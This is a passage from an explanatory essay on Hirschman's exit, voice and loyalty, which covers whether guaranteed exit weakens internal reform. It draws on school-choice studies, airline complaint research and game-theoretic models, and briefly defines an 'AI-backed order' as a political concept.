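# Exit, Voice and Loyalty: Does Guaranteed Exit Weaken Internal Reform?

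## What are exit, voice and loyalty?

The economist Albert O. Hirschman used the terms exit, voice and loyalty to describe how people respond when an organization they rely on gets worse. Exit is leaving, voice is staying and trying to change things, and loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave. Hirschman set out the terms in his 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Responses to Decline in Firms, Organizations, and States*, and researchers have since applied them to trade unions, schools, political parties, marriages and emigration. Schoppa put the number of works citing the book at more than 30,000 in *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reflection on its first fifty years.

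The book's lasting puzzle is how exit and voice affect each other. People who can easily leave have less reason to stay and push for improvements, but managers may listen to them more closely because they could leave. It is therefore unclear whether the founders of a community or state make it easier or harder to reform from within when they promise that anyone may leave.

### The Nigerian railways

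Hirschman ran into the problem in Nigeria in the 1960s, while he was studying projects that the World Bank had financed. The state railway was losing freight to trucks, even peanuts, which travelled some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. A railway ought to beat trucks at carrying bulky cargo that far. Hirschman could find local reasons why the truckers did so well, but he could not explain why the railway's administrators went on for years without fixing its more glaring faults, when the visible loss of business to a competitor should have frightened them into improving.

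In his 1970 book, Hirschman answered that the trucks had made the railway's failures easier to tolerate. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, and they were also the people most likely to have made trouble for the management. The railway lost their revenue, but it was a public enterprise, and its managers could be fairly confident that the national treasury would cover the gap. A furious public with no other way to move its goods would have troubled them much more. Hirschman suspected that something similar happened in public schools that compete with private ones.

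Nigeria is a single case, and Hirschman arrived at the mechanism by reasoning rather than by testing it. He had no similar country without trucks to compare it with.

Nigeria also shaped the book in another way. The historian Adelman recounts in *Listen Closely* that Hirschman's field notes from 1966 were full of complaints from farmers about freight rates and from merchants about tax collectors who cheated, but his published analysis stayed hopeful. When the Biafran war broke out soon afterwards, he was dismayed that he had missed what was in his own notebooks. He was still dismayed when he began a fellowship year at Stanford, where he wrote the book among students protesting against the Vietnam War and began corresponding with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

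### Slack and recuperation

A railway that can run badly for years has what Hirschman called slack, a gap between how well an organization performs and how well it could perform with the same resources. Hirschman disagreed with the standard economics of his day, which held that a competitive firm is always near its best and that one that falls behind fails and loses its customers to a better one. He thought this was wrong about firms and even more wrong about states. Rich societies produce much more than they need to survive, so their organizations can deteriorate a long way before anything collapses. He also thought that slack keeps coming back because people get careless or comfortable, and no design prevents that for good.

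Slack lets decline go unnoticed, but it also gives an organization the reserves and time to recover. Hirschman called recovery from decline "recuperation", and it is the real subject of the book. Adelman points out that "recuperating", "recovery" and "renewal" recur throughout the text, though readers mostly remember the three words of the title. Hirschman was interested in exit and voice as the two ways the people in charge learn that something has gone wrong and come under pressure to fix it.

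That focus on repair changes what counts as success. A dissatisfied customer who finds a better supplier has solved her own problem, but the old supplier may not improve, and that matters a great deal to anyone who still has to use it.

### What managers learn from exit and from voice

Exit can prompt a firm to improve by reducing its revenue. When quality drops, some customers leave, and managers who dislike losing the revenue look for the cause. The firm recovers only if the losses are large enough to notice and slow enough to survive. Hirschman therefore argues that a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, who leave early and so warn the managers, and inert ones, who keep paying while the firm fixes the problem. Exit doesn't have this effect if the managers don't need the money, as on the Nigerian railway.

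Exit can also fail as a signal if the number of customers never changes. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article that shares the book's main title and first appeared in 1974, describes customers who switch back and forth between equally bad suppliers. Each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none of them learns that anyone is unhappy. When the numbers do change, the reason is hard to tell. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short glossary entry, notes that a person who left a group may have had a complaint or may simply have moved to a new community.

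In the book, Hirschman defined voice broadly as any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping from it, whether by petitioning the management, appealing over its head or stirring up public opinion. Grumbling, voting and rioting all count. In the later article, he contrasted the "rich and detailed" information in voice with the lack of information in silent exit, and he thought the difference was greatest where the supplier does not know how to do the job well. His example was day care for small children. Demand for it arrived before anybody really knew how to provide it, so providers needed parents to explain what was going wrong rather than silently withdraw their children.

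Economists of the time tended to take the opposite view. Schoppa retells Hirschman's exchange with Milton Friedman, who favoured school vouchers because they let parents express their views directly, by moving their children, instead of through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that a person with less training in economics might naively suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them!"

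Voice has a serious handicap, though, because it takes more effort than exit. Leaving a shop is easy, while a campaign takes time and perhaps money. If the campaign succeeds, everybody benefits, including those who did nothing, so each person has a reason to wait for somebody else to do the work. Hirschman thought that much of what passes for apathy is this kind of waiting. He later came to think he had overstated the handicap. The protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake, and that joining a movement can feel like the next best thing to achieving its goal. He expected this mostly where the public interest is at stake. For example, people protest against a food company when its product is a health hazard, but stop buying the product when it only tastes worse.

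He also revised his view of exit, which is not always easy, even for people who feel no loyalty. A firm that has spent years teaching a specialist supplier how to make a part would have to repeat that effort with a new one, so it has good reason to complain before leaving.

### Two kinds of voice

Some people complain because they cannot leave. In the book, Hirschman treats this kind of voice as what remains after others have exited. On this view, anyone who has not left may protest, and where nobody can leave, as in many states and most families with small children, voice is the only option. Voice should therefore increase as exit becomes harder.

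Others could leave but choose not to, at least for now, because they think they have a fair chance of changing the organization and would rather take that chance than the certainty of going elsewhere. They also have a reason to try voice first, since they can still leave if protest fails but usually can't protest from inside once they have left. Large American universities reasoned this way about their shareholdings in the early 1970s. The old Wall Street rule was to sell the stock if you disliked the management. But when campaigners pressed the universities over issues such as pollution and racial discrimination, Hirschman reports, they generally decided to keep their shares and use them to push for policy changes. Discussions at Yale led to the advice to sell only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed.

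If an organization makes leaving truly easy, it no longer hears protest from people who speak up because they cannot leave. Any remaining protest has to come from people who would rather protest than leave.

The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1974, as Schoppa recounts, that whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions, though Hirschman sometimes wrote as though people must choose between exit and voice. A person can protest while leaving, or stay and keep quiet while the organization declines. Barry was right about this, and the silent stayers are easy to forget because they appear neither in the departure figures nor among the protesters. People can also speak long after they have left. Adelman gives the case of James Mattis, who resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 over his disagreements with President Trump and publicly criticized him only in June 2020.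 Mattis had left the administration but not the country. Exit is always from a particular organization, and a person who leaves one may still have a voice in a larger one that contains it.

### What loyalty does

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, makes members slower to leave and more willing to speak up, because people who mean to stay have good reason to want problems fixed. This is nearly the opposite of the ordinary sense, in which a loyal member is one who does not make trouble. The delay in leaving is useful because it keeps demanding members inside while their complaints could still do some good.

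Loyalty also makes the threat to leave effective. A customer with no attachment leaves without bothering to threaten, and a member who has no way out cannot threaten credibly. The threat comes from people who would much rather stay but could leave, and who will try everything else first. Hirschman's loyalty therefore has a limit. If members were so attached that no decline could make them leave, managers would have nothing to fear.

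Loyalty is the weakest of the three concepts, as critics noticed early. Barry called it an "ad hoc equation-filler", a quantity that Hirschman could adjust to fit nearly any outcome, and Adelman thinks that Hirschman treated it as more of a default setting than an active choice. The Tufts University entry, for instance, takes the choice of voice over exit as evidence of loyalty. That is harmless as a definition, but it becomes circular if loyalty is then used to explain why people chose voice. Loyalty helps explain that choice only when there is separate evidence of attachment, such as long membership or family ties.

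### Guaranteed exit, AI-backed orders and correctable orders

Guaranteed exit is a right to leave that the rules establish in advance and that the rulers cannot withdraw at will. The term is not Hirschman's, and the closest idea in his work is "institutionalized exit", which *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) used for the regular practice of moving away from a quarrel or a bad chief. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who were unhappy with their chief left to join a band they believed was better run. Hirschman judged that where people can always settle disputes this way, voice is likely to stay limited. But those bands relied on custom and open land, while a guarantee restrains rulers who might otherwise stop people from leaving. Even with a guarantee, a person may lack the money to leave or have nowhere to go, and Hirschman noted that differences in wealth make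 the ability to "vote with one's feet" very unequal in modern societies.

An AI-backed order is a political order in which AI systems do most of the work of monitoring and enforcing the rules. In today's states, police officers, inspectors and clerks do that work. No existing state fully fits the description, and Hirschman, who died in 2012, wrote nothing about such an order. Claims about how exit and voice would work in one are therefore inferences from states, unions and other organizations that people run, or from software that already enforces rules on a smaller scale.

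A correctable order is one whose mistakes people can still notice and reverse peacefully. A population that can see what is wrong but has no way to change it does not live in a correctable order, and neither does one that votes regularly but cannot find out what its rulers are doing. An order can be correctable without being good, as when a harsh government can lose an election, and a kind government that nobody could ever remove or overrule may not be correctable. Correction usually comes through internal reform, which is a change in the rules or the leadership made by people who remain under them.

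### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that guaranteed exit weakens internal reform. The members most likely to press for change are among the first to leave, and those who remain have a less effective voice without them. This is called the drain effect. Schoppa describes Hirschman's picture of it as hydraulic, with exit releasing pressure that would otherwise go into voice. Rulers may even welcome the departures. Emigration acts as a safety valve when they use it to get rid of discontented people and reduce the pressure for change.

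The rival prediction is that guaranteed exit strengthens internal reform. Rulers listen to protesters because they could credibly leave, and the rulers cannot avoid this pressure by closing the border. This gain in voice is the leverage effect. In some formal models, voice has no power without the option of exit. The size of the effect should depend on how much the rulers lose when a member leaves, which is called dependence.

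## How can easy exit remove the people who would press for change?

The drain effect depends on who leaves first when an organization gets worse. In chapter 4 of his 1970 book, Hirschman compared a fall in quality with a rise in price. If a bakery charges a dollar more for a loaf, every customer loses a dollar, and the first to leave are those who barely thought the bread worth buying. If the bread gets worse instead, some customers hardly notice, but for those who care a great deal about good bread, the change is as bad as a large price rise. These customers may have enjoyed the bakery more than anybody else did, but they are the first to leave if a better one is within reach, and they may be happy to pay more there.

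Hirschman expected these people to be the best at complaining, because they notice the decline early, can explain what is wrong, and care enough to keep pressing managers about it. Their concern for quality also makes them likely to leave. Once they have gone, managers hear fewer and vaguer complaints, quality can fall further, and the most demanding of the remaining customers start looking elsewhere.

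Hirschman's main example was schools. When a city's public schools deteriorate, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. He accepted that losing pupils might push the public schools to improve a little, but he thought this mattered much less than losing the parents who would have fought hardest for improvement if they had had no alternative.

### Selection, substitution and critical mass

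Easy exit can weaken voice through selection, substitution or a loss of critical mass, which are easily confused. Selection occurs when the members who would press hardest for change are more likely than the rest to leave. Substitution occurs when the option of leaving makes people less inclined to speak up. Somebody who can leave easily has less reason to spend her evenings in meetings, and this would be true even if all the members were identical. Even people who never leave may stay quiet because they know they could leave. Critical mass is lost when too few people remain to act effectively. A strike needs enough strikers to stop the work, so losing one more activist may make no difference or may end the strike.

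A fall in complaints after exit becomes easier could come from selection or from substitution, and it doesn't show by itself that reform has become less likely.

Suppose an organization has 100 members. Twenty are vocal and supply 3 units of pressure each, and eighty are quiet and supply 0.5 each, for a total of 100 units. Reform needs 60. If 15 vocal members leave, pressure falls to 55 and reform fails. If 15 members leave at random, about 3 of them will be vocal and 12 quiet, so pressure falls only to 85. Because reform needs a critical mass, it would survive the loss of 13 vocal members, which leaves 61 units, but not the loss of 14, which leaves 58.

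Substitution could stop the reform even if the members who leave are no more likely to press for change than those who stay. Suppose 15 of the 100 members leave at random and the other 85 each put in 30 percent less effort because they know they can leave too. Pressure then falls from 100 to 59.5.

The illustration assumes that nobody takes the leavers' place. After the 15 vocal members leave, the reformers are only 5 units short, which two quiet members would make up if they became vocal. It also assumes that reform needs 60 units however many people remain. If the requirement were 0.6 units per member, the remaining 85 would need 51 units and would have 55. A fixed requirement makes sense if the reformers have to outlast a police force or a full treasury, but less sense if they have to win a vote among the remaining members.

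### The lazy monopoly

In chapter 5, Hirschman described a "lazy monopoly," whose managers would rather have a quiet life than the largest possible profit. They may welcome some competition because it takes away the customers who cause them the most trouble. Economists usually worry about a different kind of monopoly, one that overcharges its customers, and they expect competition to help.

The US Post Office was one of Hirschman's examples. People who badly needed fast and reliable communication could telephone or send a telegram, so they had less reason to campaign for better mail. People who could not afford the alternatives had to put up with the service. He saw something similar in Latin American electricity companies, whose most demanding customers could install their own generators or move away. The Nigerian railway also fits this pattern.

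This kind of exit has to be partial, because if everybody could leave, the managers would lose their income and have to improve or close. The managers of a lazy monopoly are comfortable because the alternative is good enough to attract their critics but too expensive or inconvenient for most other customers. Hirschman concluded that a little competition could be worse than none. It seems that a right to leave could have the same result if everyone held it but only the better-off could use it.

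### What happened when parents could leave

American parents have far more ways to leave their local public school than they did in 1970. Many states now have charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of the local school district, and some states let children attend a public school in another district. *School Choice and the Future of American Democracy* (Abernathy, 2005) examines whether public schools would become more isolated as a result.

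Much of the research has measured how active parents are in the schools they choose. *Institutional Arrangements and the Creation of Social Capital* (Schneider, Teske and colleagues, 2014; first published in 1997) linked public school choice to greater parental involvement and to social capital, the ties and trust that help people act together. *Institutional Change and Coproduction of Public Services* (Bifulco and Ladd) found that parents were more involved in charter schools than in otherwise similar public schools, especially in urban elementary schools. Education Week (2007) reported on a national survey comparison by the researcher Jack Buckley, in which parents took part most in public schools they had chosen but least in private religious schools, which parents also choose.

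Cox and Witko (2008), in *School Choice and the Creation of Social Capital Reexamined*, doubted the claim by Schneider and his colleagues that choosing a school makes parents active. They argued that involvement depends mostly on the parents and on the school. If involvement comes from the parents, they take it with them when they move, and the old school loses it. The drain effect is smaller if choosing a school is what makes parents active, because some of their activity is then new and was never part of the old school.

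Cook, Kogan and colleagues (2019), in *Government Privatization and Political Participation*, instead studied the districts that families left. They examined school board elections in 265 Ohio districts between 1999 and 2011, while charter enrollment in the state grew from under 10,000 students to over 100,000. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in voting between districts where charter enrollment grew quickly and districts where it grew slowly. An increase of one percentage point in charter enrollment, or about 40 students in an average district, was associated with 2.5 to 4 percent fewer votes, or about 100 to 160 fewer for each open seat.

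The parents who left could still vote and still paid local property taxes, but they had less at stake in how the district ran its schools. Stéphane Lavertu, one of the four researchers, told Education Week (2019) that the growth of charter schools might make people less active in school district politics, but had little effect on politics more widely.

This looks more like substitution than selection. The drop came mainly from fewer new voters, while people who had voted in the previous odd-year election largely kept voting. If the most committed voters had lost interest first, the number of regular voters should have fallen. Departures alone are also hard to square with the size of the drop, because forty students have at most about 80 parents, fewer than the number of missing votes. Either the estimate is too high or some people outside those families also lost interest.

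The drop was largest in districts with many poor, minority and low-achieving students, and it modestly reduced the share of voters there who were black or had children.

McIlwain, Reckhow and Gordon (2025), in *School Choice and Household Participation in School District Politics*, matched Michigan student records to the voter file by address, which let them study individual households. They focused on school bond elections, in which residents decide whether a district may borrow money. When these were held in odd years, with little else on the ballot, turnout was 15 percent lower in households that sent children to another district and 12 percent lower in households that used charter schools.

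This does not prove that leaving the local school made people stop voting, since these families may have voted less anyway. Michigan students who use school choice are more likely than others to be poor or black, and McIlwain and colleagues point out that their families are not the usual voters in bond elections. In Hirschman's example, by contrast, the parents with the most influence leave for private schools. But voting is only one kind of voice. Michigan parents have to find out which districts accept outsiders and apply during each district's application period, so those who manage it may be unusually determined, and they might have been good at pressing a principal for changes.

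It is also unclear how much the lost votes mattered. Cook and colleagues found little evidence that charter growth changed how well incumbents did or how often school boards changed members. But they compared enrollment in August with elections a few months later, so they would have missed damage that built up over many years. They also cite research that found math and reading scores improved in districts facing charter competition, and other research that found financial strain. A district may therefore hear less from its voters and still improve because it is losing students, a more hopeful result than Hirschman expected.

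### Complaints about airlines

If easy exit reduces voice, customers should complain more where one company dominates and leaving is harder. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) tested this in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, using Twitter complaints to US airlines.

The three economists collected tweets that mentioned any of seven large airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. Removing retweets and irrelevant messages left about 3.9 million tweets, about 36 percent of them from users whose profiles named a US city with a major airport. For each airline, city and day, they compared the number of tweets with the number of flights that were canceled or left more than 15 minutes late.

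The researchers measured how much the number of tweets rose on days when an airline's flights from a city were later than usual for that airline and city. Simply counting complaints in each city could have been misleading, because a dominant airline might also provide worse service and draw more complaints for that reason. They also compared airlines in the same city on the same day to remove the general effect of bad weather.

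Customers complained more when service got worse. When delays and cancellations rose by one standard deviation, a measure of variation, tweets rose by 0.078 standard deviations. This effect is small, but it was much larger for dominant airlines. The response was about 85 percent larger in cities where an airline ran between 30 and 50 percent of the flights than in cities where it ran less than 15 percent, and more than twice as large where it ran over half. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) reported the same pattern in the peer-reviewed version, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*.

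At first sight this supports the idea that people speak up when they cannot easily leave. But Gans and colleagues have a different explanation, which relies on what economists call a relational contract. This is an unwritten bargain that both sides keep because they expect to deal with each other again. A passenger tells the airline about a problem instead of leaving, and the airline makes it up to her. The airline keeps its side of the bargain only if losing her would cost more than the compensation:

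$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(p-c-sB) \ge B$$

Here *B* is the compensation, *p* is the fare, *c* is the cost of carrying the passenger and *s* is the chance that something goes wrong on a trip. The part in brackets is the airline's average profit per trip after paying for future problems. δ, which is between 0 and 1, is how much the airline values money next period compared with money now. The passenger complains only if *B* is at least as large as *C*, her cost of complaining.

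Suppose δ is 0.9, so that the fraction equals 9. An airline that makes $20 from each of a passenger's trips would lose $180 if she left, so it could afford to compensate her well. If competition reduced its profit to $1 a trip, it would pay her no more than $9. If she needed at least $10 to make complaining worth the effort, she would then not complain.

More competition reduces voice in this model because it makes each customer less valuable. Gans wrote in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017), a Digitopoly blog post about the research, that a firm with market power "would like to talk before separation". The bargain can also fail if there is only one airline, because a passenger who left would soon have to come back and the airline could safely ignore her threat to leave. The model predicts the most voice where one company is dominant but its customers still have an alternative.

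The airlines' replies fit this explanation. The airlines publicly answered about 21 percent of the tweets. An airline was more likely to answer people from cities where it ran over 30 percent of the flights, or people who mentioned a frequent-flyer program. Those customers were probably worth more to it. If they had been complaining only because they were stuck, the airline would have had less reason to favor them.

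Some customers may still switch companies instead of complaining. Gans and colleagues describe earlier work by Beard, Macher and Mayo, who found fewer complaints to the federal telecommunications regulator in more competitive telephone markets. Complaints to a regulator are harder to explain as part of a friendly bargain between a company and its customer.

If the relational-contract explanation is right, though, making exit harder is a poor way to get more voice. Customers in concentrated markets spoke up because the airline would have lost a lot if they had left, and they would have no such reason if they couldn't leave at all.

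We can learn little about selection from the airline research because the three economists could not see who stopped flying with an airline. They inferred how easy it was to leave from each airline's share of the flights. They also did not show that complaints improved service. A discussant of an earlier version raised this issue in *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty* (2016), a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, asking whether voice helps to discipline firms and whether it can take the place of exit. Compensating one passenger is also very different from changing the rules for everybody, since an airline can satisfy a valuable customer with a voucher and keep running late.

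### When should the drain effect occur?

The drain effect occurs only if the people who leave would have pressed for change. People also leave for work, for family or because they have lost interest, and an organization that loses mostly quiet members keeps most of its voice. In the example of 100 members, if 15 quiet members left, pressure would fall only from 100 to 92.5.

Reformers will leave only if they also have somewhere better to go. When the best school in a city starts to decline, its most demanding parents cannot find a better one, so they have good reason to stay and complain. Hirschman therefore expected voice to protect the best organizations more than the mediocre ones, and the gap between them to grow.

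Easy exit reduces the pressure for change only if the people who leave lose their voice in the organization and nobody takes their place. Parents in Ohio could still vote in district elections after moving their children to other schools, but someone who moves to another country may lose the right to vote or find it difficult to use. New campaigners are more likely to emerge if the remaining members can find each other and learn how to campaign, and less likely if only the people who left knew how the organization worked.

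Finally, the people in charge must be able to bear the loss of members. The Nigerian railway could rely on the treasury for money, and a lazy monopoly still has the customers who cannot afford to leave. Managers or rulers without such protection lose something they need each time a member leaves, which gives them a reason to listen before more people follow.

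## When does the option to leave strengthen those who stay and protest?

The option to leave strengthens protesters if their rulers would rather give way than lose them. Political scientists have modeled this leverage with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other will do. Their models help explain why the same right to leave can make one person's protest effective and lead another not to bother protesting.

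### A game between a government and a citizen

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, described a game between a government and one citizen. The government has already taken a benefit worth 1 from her, perhaps by raising her taxes or cutting a service. She can leave, protest, or carry on as before, which counts as loyalty in the model even if she feels none. If she protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay.

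| Outcome | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and keeps quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

*E* is what leaving is worth to her, compared with staying and accepting the loss. *c* is the burden of protesting, which may be a few evenings of her time or a prison sentence. *L* is what the government gains from keeping her, such as her vote or her investment in the economy. Both *c* and *L* are above zero.

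Game theorists solve such a game by starting at the end. A citizen whose protest has failed will leave only if *E* is above 0. If it isn't, the government can safely ignore her, because it will keep both the benefit and the citizen. If *E* is above 0, the government must choose between the benefit, worth 1, and the citizen, worth *L*, and it gives way only if *L* is above 1. Clark and colleagues call such a government "dependent" on her, and otherwise "autonomous". She can foresee all this, so she protests only if she expects to win and if winning is worth at least as much as leaving, after the cost of protest. Protest therefore brings reform only when

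$$0 < E \le 1-c \quad \text{and} \quad L > 1$$

Suppose *c* is 0.2 and *L* is 1.5. If *E* is −0.2, the citizen would rather accept her loss than leave. The government would ignore a protest, because that gives it 2.5 instead of 1.5, so she keeps quiet. If *E* is 0.5, she would leave if her protest were ignored, and the government would get only 1. It prefers 1.5, so it gives way, and she gets 0.8 instead of the 0.5 she would get by leaving without protesting. If *E* is 0.9, the government would still give way to a protest, but she leaves at once because 0.9 is more than 0.8.

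The departure at 0.9 is wasteful because she and the government get 1.9 between them, instead of the 2.3 a protest would have given them. Clark and colleagues see the same waste when wealthy parents who could force a public school to improve send their children to a private one.

If *L* is only 0.5, her option to leave gives her no leverage, because the government would rather lose her than give up the benefit, even if she protests. She leaves without protesting if *E* is 0.5 or 0.9, and stays without protesting if it is −0.2.

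Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave by judging whether protest might work. Clark and colleagues reverse this and argue that protest works only if people might otherwise leave.

### When rulers can afford to lose people

A government may depend on its engineers and care little about losing its farmhands, so *L* must be worked out separately for each group. It also changes with the government's other sources of income. Clark and colleagues argue that rulers who live off oil or copper need taxpayers less and can ignore them more easily. In seventeenth-century England, by contrast, the Crown needed money from merchants and wool producers whose wealth was hard to count and easy to hide, so it had to become more responsive to them.

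These historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Clark and colleagues also cite a statistical study by Freeman and Quinn, who found that unequal dictatorships were much more likely to become democracies if they were open to international finance. That fits the model, but the study concerns money, which can usually leave a country more easily than people can.

Leverage may also help only the people who have it. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments protected industries that relied on advanced technology and highly skilled people, who could go elsewhere, while preying on the general population. Nor is it necessarily good when a government gives way and restores a benefit it took, since that benefit may have been an unfair privilege.

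Clark and colleagues then let the government decide whether to take the benefit. If the government depends on a citizen who could leave, it leaves the benefit alone, so she has nothing to protest about. They mention the Wallenberg family, who reportedly controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". According to Schoppa, even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have taken its money abroad. Researchers who measure power by counting protests would miss this kind of influence.

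### How a guarantee affects different people

A guaranteed right to leave raises *E* for people the rulers might otherwise have stopped or punished, but it doesn't by itself raise *L*. Suppose the right adds 0.4 to everybody's exit payoff, while *c* stays at 0.2 and *L* at 1.5.

| E before | E after | Response before | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.4 | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
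| −0.2 | 0.2 | Keeps quiet | Protests and wins |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Protests and wins | Leaves at once |

Guaranteed exit gives leverage to citizens who were almost able to leave. It also leads those who were already protesting successfully to leave, and it does not help those with the worst prospects elsewhere.

So far each citizen has bargained alone, and the government could satisfy one without changing anything for the others. But internal reform usually changes the rules for everyone. Suppose 100 citizens have each lost a benefit worth 1, and the government must return it to all of them or none. The government loses 100 if it returns the benefit, and 1.5 for each protester who leaves if it refuses. It therefore returns the benefit only if at least 67 protesters would otherwise leave.

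In a hypothetical country of 100 people, *E* is 0.5 for 10 people, −0.2 for 70 and −0.8 for 20. Without a guarantee, only the first 10 can threaten to leave. The government would lose 15 if they left, so it refuses to return the benefit. With the guarantee, those 10 leave at once, but the 70 can credibly threaten to follow. The government would lose 105 by refusing them and 90 by returning the benefit to the 90 people who remain, so it gives way.

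The same guarantee under the same government prevents reform if the groups are swapped, so that 70 people start at 0.5 and 10 start at −0.2. Without a guarantee, the 70 can win reform because losing them would cost the government 105. With the guarantee, all 70 leave. Only 10 of the remaining 30 people can threaten to follow, and losing them would cost the government 15, while reform would cost it 30.

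In this second country, the government would have done better to leave the benefit alone. Keeping all 100 people would have been worth 150 to it, whereas taking the benefit gives it only 130 (100 from the benefit and 30 from the 20 people who stay). A government that can foresee an exodus may therefore behave better under a guarantee, even where protest would fail afterwards. The drain effect is a greater danger when harm comes from mistakes or slow decline.

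A real guarantee of exit would also strengthen the protests of people with savings or sought-after skills more than those of everyone else. Clark and colleagues call it a "central irony" of politics that the people who most need protest to succeed, because they have nowhere better to go, are the least likely to be heard.

These people can benefit when the government can't tell who would leave, because someone who has to stay can then protest as if she were ready to go. With *L* at 1.5, the government does best to give way if there is at least a two-thirds chance that a protester would leave. A guarantee that makes departure plausible for many people might therefore protect some who could never use it.

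### Bargaining over what both sides would lose

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats voice as a way for citizens to organize and bargain with their leaders. The leaders choose a policy *x* between 0 and 1, which gives the citizens *x* and the leaders 1 − *x*. If the citizens leave, they get *q*<sub>C</sub> and the leaders get *q*<sub>L</sub>. These add up to less than 1, and the difference is a surplus that both sides can share if the citizens stay.

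Citizens who haven't organized get no share of it. The leaders offer them just enough to stop them leaving, which is *q*<sub>C</sub>. If the citizens pay a cost *w* to organize, they can bargain, and in the model each side gets half the surplus. The policy is then

$$x = \frac{1+q_C-q_L}{2}$$

and organizing is worth the trouble if

$$w < \frac{1-q_C-q_L}{2}$$

Suppose *q*<sub>L</sub> is 0.2 and organizing reduces the citizens' payoff by *w* = 0.15. If leaving is worth 0.3 to them, they would get 0.3 without organizing and 0.55 with it, before subtracting *w*. The gain of 0.25 is more than *w*, so they organize and end up with 0.40. If leaving is worth 0.6, they would get 0.6 without organizing and 0.7 with it, again before subtracting *w*. The gain of 0.1 is less than *w*, so they don't organize. They have less voice than in the first case but are better off, with 0.6 instead of 0.40.

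Gehlbach distinguishes a static and a dynamic effect of exit. The static effect is that once people have organized, a better exit option gets them a better bargain, as Hirschman also noticed. The dynamic effect is that a better exit option makes people less likely to organize, because their leaders already have to treat them fairly well. Gehlbach thinks some of the disagreement about exit comes from treating voice and influence as the same thing, when easier exit can increase people's influence while reducing their voice.

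Leaders' dependence on citizens matters here too, because it encourages citizens to organize. If *q*<sub>L</sub> falls from 0.2 to 0, so that leaders would have nothing if citizens left, citizens whose exit is worth 0.6 can get 0.8 by bargaining and now have good reason to organize. In Gehlbach's example from 1990s Russia, workers often quietly accepted long delays in their wages. The delays were concentrated among employers who dominated the local job market and had little to fear if workers left, so the workers could expect little from bargaining.

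He also separates two meanings of loyalty. Loyalty that makes leaving painful acts like a tax on exit. It may push people into organizing, but it leaves them worse off because their leaders can get away with offering them less. Loyalty that makes people feel responsible for fighting for their rights makes organizing easier and can make them better off.

Leaders in this model always want to make organizing harder, but may not want to restrict exit. Suppose they reduce the value of leaving from 0.55 to 0.45, with *w* = 0.15 and *q*<sub>L</sub> = 0.2 as before. Before the restriction, the citizens are unorganized and the leaders keep 0.45. Afterwards, the citizens organize and the leaders keep only 0.375. The citizens also do worse, getting 0.475 after the cost of organizing instead of 0.55. This may be why dictators sometimes let people emigrate while cracking down on dissent at home. Guaranteeing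 exit would stop leaders from restricting it, but they could still make organizing harder.

Nobody leaves in Gehlbach's model. The citizens are identical and the leaders know exactly what it takes to keep them, so the model can't represent an organization losing its most outspoken members. He notes that leaders facing a mixed population might choose to let the outspoken ones leave.

### Exit for people who have little voice

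In both models, people with poor exit options do badly, and one response is to improve those options. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argued that democratic theorists had concentrated on votes and debate and neglected how the ability to leave could help people who are rarely heard. Many of these people lack the education and connections needed to campaign effectively, but if they can leave, officials have a reason to find out what they want. Warren therefore expected well-designed exit to encourage voice.

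According to *Exit, Voice, and Democracy* (2011), a blog post that quotes Warren's article at length, the help he had in mind included plentiful jobs or a state-guaranteed minimum income, either of which makes it easier for employees to leave an abusive boss. Warren distrusted markets on their own because they favor people who already have money. As Schoppa describes Warren's proposal, school vouchers would give every parent the choice that rich parents already have.

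Warren did not want exit to replace voice everywhere. He accepted that some common goods need a monopoly, because people who opt out can ruin them for the rest, as a worker who breaks a strike weakens the union. States are monopolies of this kind, and a person who leaves one can lose her career, language and family ties. He concluded that "the greater the costs of exit to individuals, the greater the need for voice."

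The blog post objects that Warren hardly considers leaving the state itself, except as a kind of free-riding, as when the rich move their money abroad. Most of the exits he recommends also depend on a state that pays for them or makes them possible. This limits how far his argument applies to leaving a political order. Someone who quits a job can live on public benefits while she looks for another, but she would need other support if she left the order that pays those benefits.

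Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, discusses a case closer to exit from a state. He argues that citizens can press states to change their laws by leaving legal orders they consider unjustified, and that this sometimes works better than public debate. His example is federalism, in which people can move between regions with different laws.

### Trouble in the middle

In a 2022 article, Schoppa argues that people have power when leaving is easy and also when it is very hard, but have less when the difficulty is somewhere in between. He therefore disagrees that people gain power only from being able to leave.

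When leaving is very easy, rulers who need their people must satisfy them, as in the model of Clark and colleagues. People also have a strong reason to act together when nobody can leave. Schoppa borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water, so the increase would hurt everyone, and everyone would know that it hurt the others too. Each person could then expect others to join a protest, which would make joining less risky. People who stay in one place for a long time also get to know each other, and organizers can use those ties.

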